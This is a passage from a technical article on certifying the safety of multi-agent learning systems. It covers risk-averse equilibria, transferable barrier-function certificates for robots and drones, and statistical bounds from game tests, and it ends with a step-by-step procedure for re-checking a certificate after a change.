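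The experiments fall outside these conditions, as Zhang and Mazumdar partly acknowledge. In a grid world with a discount factor of 0.99, two agents could cooperate for a reward of 2 each per step, or one could earn 3 by exploiting the other's cooperation. If both tried to exploit, both earned nothing. Ten risk-averse training runs gave similar reward curves, while ten risk-neutral runs differed widely and some may never have converged. In a chase game where two pursuers learned to catch a fixed opponent, the risk-averse method averaged a reward of 36.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 35.5 and 4.9 for a standard method called MAPPO. The chase used ε = 0.02 and τ = 1, which makes the left side of the uniqueness condition 0.0064, when it must exceed 1. These results show that risk aversion can make training more consistent, but they do not test the theorem for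 Markov games.

The method does not contradict the impossibility theorems for Nash equilibria, because an RQE is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For identical agents, the RQE also cannot approach a Nash equilibrium in every game, because ε and τ would both have to go to zero, but their product has to stay above ¼. If ε goes to zero, τ has to grow without limit, and each agent approaches the policy with the best worst-case reward.

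This caution has some value for safety. Let G be the minimum in the objective above. By definition, agent i's expected reward against any policy p is at least

G − D(p, π₋ᵢ)/τᵢ.

Suppose τ = 5, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a partner that chose left or right equally often switches to always keeping right. Then D = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so agent i still earns at least G − 0.14. Such a guarantee is useful when partners are unfamiliar. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses RQEs to train agents to work with unfamiliar partners and reports that risk aversion can also stop agents from free-riding on others' work. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) applies RQEs to agents that estimate rewards from weighted features instead of a full table.

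However, the guarantee concerns the agent's own reward, and uniqueness can be harmful. Swapping "left" and "right" doesn't change the corridor game, so it can't change a unique equilibrium either. Each robot must therefore keep left exactly half the time, and half of all encounters are head-on. A method that guarantees a unique equilibrium and treats the two sides alike cannot teach the robots to keep left. In another of Zhang and Mazumdar's experiments, greater risk aversion made the inspected party comply more often but the inspector audit less often.

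### Reusing certificates for more agents or new surroundings

A certificate for the physical system can cover new situations if it depends only on each agent's immediate surroundings. GCBF+ (Songyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one neural network as the barrier function for every agent. The network reads a graph of the agent's neighbours and nearby obstacles. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single function that meets the method's conditions keeps any number of agents safe, and they ran simulations with up to 1,024 agents. According to Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, nobody verified that the trained network meets those conditions. The evidence that it works in larger groups therefore comes from experiments rather than from the proof.

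Zhou and colleagues transfer controllers and certificates from small systems to large ones with matching local structure. Such a transfer still requires checking how the agents' influences add up. In the earlier two-agent example, each agent's Lyapunov function V falls at a rate of 2V minus the neighbour's value. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so their combined influence can cancel the decrease, and the certificate no longer proves recovery. If each function fell at a rate of 3V minus the neighbours' values instead, the certificate would hold in a ring of any size, because an agent's own decrease would outweigh its neighbours' influence.

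Bhave and Khound study transfer to new obstacles. They train one barrier function on a vehicle's position and motion relative to a single obstacle, then evaluate it separately for every obstacle on a map. Their theorem requires "closure", meaning that the relative measurements are enough to determine how they will change. If some of the information needed is missing, the barrier must allow for every value it could have.

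For example, a small aircraft flying up towards an obstacle can brake only by cutting its engine and letting gravity slow it. When it flies down towards one, it can brake with its engine, which is more powerful. A barrier that uses the distance and speed but not the obstacle's direction cannot distinguish these situations. In tests with fast approaches from below, 65 starts left enough room for braking alone to prevent a collision. From those starts, the aircraft collided 16 times with this barrier and 5 times with one that used the direction.

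For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, measurements in the drone's own frame of reference satisfy closure exactly. The theorem then transfers a valid barrier to every map of fixed spherical obstacles, provided that the controls can satisfy the limits for all obstacles at once and the drone stays within the verified range of states.

The evidence for the trained quadrotor barrier is weaker than the theorem:

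| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A valid barrier transfers to every map | Proof, under the conditions above |
| The trained barrier is valid | Sampled states near its boundary: about 99.9% passed in general and 99.1% when the drone's rotation rate was zero |
| The drone avoids collisions on maps with one to four obstacles | No collisions in 576 runs from rest, half of them on maps not used in development |

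Some of those runs entered the 40-centimetre safety margin around an obstacle, by up to 25 centimetres. The controller also checked each command in a short simulation, and it replaced the command or braked in 2 to 13% of steps. No proof covers these safeguards, and without them 5 of 576 runs ended in a collision. The experiments involved one vehicle and stationary obstacles, so they provide no evidence about other learning agents that move and react.

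### Statistical evidence across games and partners

Some researchers train a neural network that reads a game's payoff table and outputs an approximate Nash equilibrium. Zhijian Duan and colleagues proved in 2023 that such a network can generalise. If its average exploitability is low on enough games drawn at random from a distribution, its average exploitability on new games from that distribution will probably be low too.

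An assessor can obtain a similar bound from a test. Suppose exploitability lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.01 over 10,000 fresh games. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, then gives 95% confidence that the true average is below 0.022. An average that low still allows the worst possible exploitability in 2% of games if results in the rest are excellent. The assessor can make a stronger statement by counting failures. If all 10,000 games pass, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of such games would fail. But a system that faces 100,000 new games a day could still fail in about 30 of them.

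The worst game in a family may also be so rare that a random sample almost never contains it. But in operation, a competitor might create that game on purpose, or a road closure might keep the traffic lights in it for a month. A change to the system can produce games outside the original distribution.

For a fixed joint policy, an assessor can sometimes replace the average with an exact worst case. The gain from any one switch is a linear function of the payoffs, so the largest gain over a range of payoffs occurs when each payoff is at one end of its range. If ten payoffs are uncertain, checking the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extreme games covers every game in between. This works for exploitability but not for the stability of learning, and it doesn't work if a network chooses a different policy for each game.

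Average scores from tests with unfamiliar partners can hide failures, just as averages over games can. DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, measures the reward that trained agents earn with partners they have not encountered before, in more than 80 test scenarios. This reveals agents that work only with their training partners. But a robot that works perfectly with 19 of 20 partner types and always crashes into the twentieth still has an average score of 95%. A certificate should list the partners in the test and report the result with the worst one separately.

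Unlike KataGo's attackers, the test partners were also not trained to find this agent's weaknesses. An assessor should therefore add partners trained to find them, and count the harms listed in the certificate instead of relying on rewards.

### Deciding whether the old certificate still holds

After a change, the assessor can decide as follows:

1. Pause learning and keep the agents within settings that the safety evidence still covers. If the change casts doubt on that evidence, switch to a fallback such as the fixed 30-second green times.
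2. Compare the change with each line of the certificate, including reward units, learning rates, exploration rates, links between agents and the physical surroundings.
3. Measure the change in the terms of the original proof. For a payoff margin, this means the largest payoff change, including measurement error. For a network proof, it means each agent's exploration rate and number of neighbours.
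4. Add up all changes since the original certification. Five payoff changes of 0.12 in the same direction would each pass a limit of 0.5, but together they come to 0.6.
5. Check that the agents' present policies lie in the basin of attraction for the new game.
6. Repeat the safety tests at the equilibrium and around it.
7. If a check fails or nobody can carry it out, withdraw the claim that depends on it. The supplier can then look for a new proof or freeze the agents and certify their fixed policies.
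8. If every check passes, repeat the exploitability and stability tests before learning resumes, in case the model behind the proof is wrong.

A provider that wants to use the EU AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance should put the limits for steps 3 to 5 in the original documentation.

Suppose the two corridor robots each keep left 90% of the time, and their owner adds a bonus of 0.3 for keeping right, next to the charging points. The payoff change is below ½, so "both keep left" is still a strict equilibrium. Learning now favours left only if the other robot keeps left more than 65% of the time, and 90% is well above that. If the safety tests also pass, the certificate still holds.

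Later, the warehouse operator paints a footpath for workers along the left side of the corridor. The rewards and learning rules stay the same, so the robots pass steps 3 to 5 again. They fail step 6 because, at the stable equilibrium, they now move towards people.
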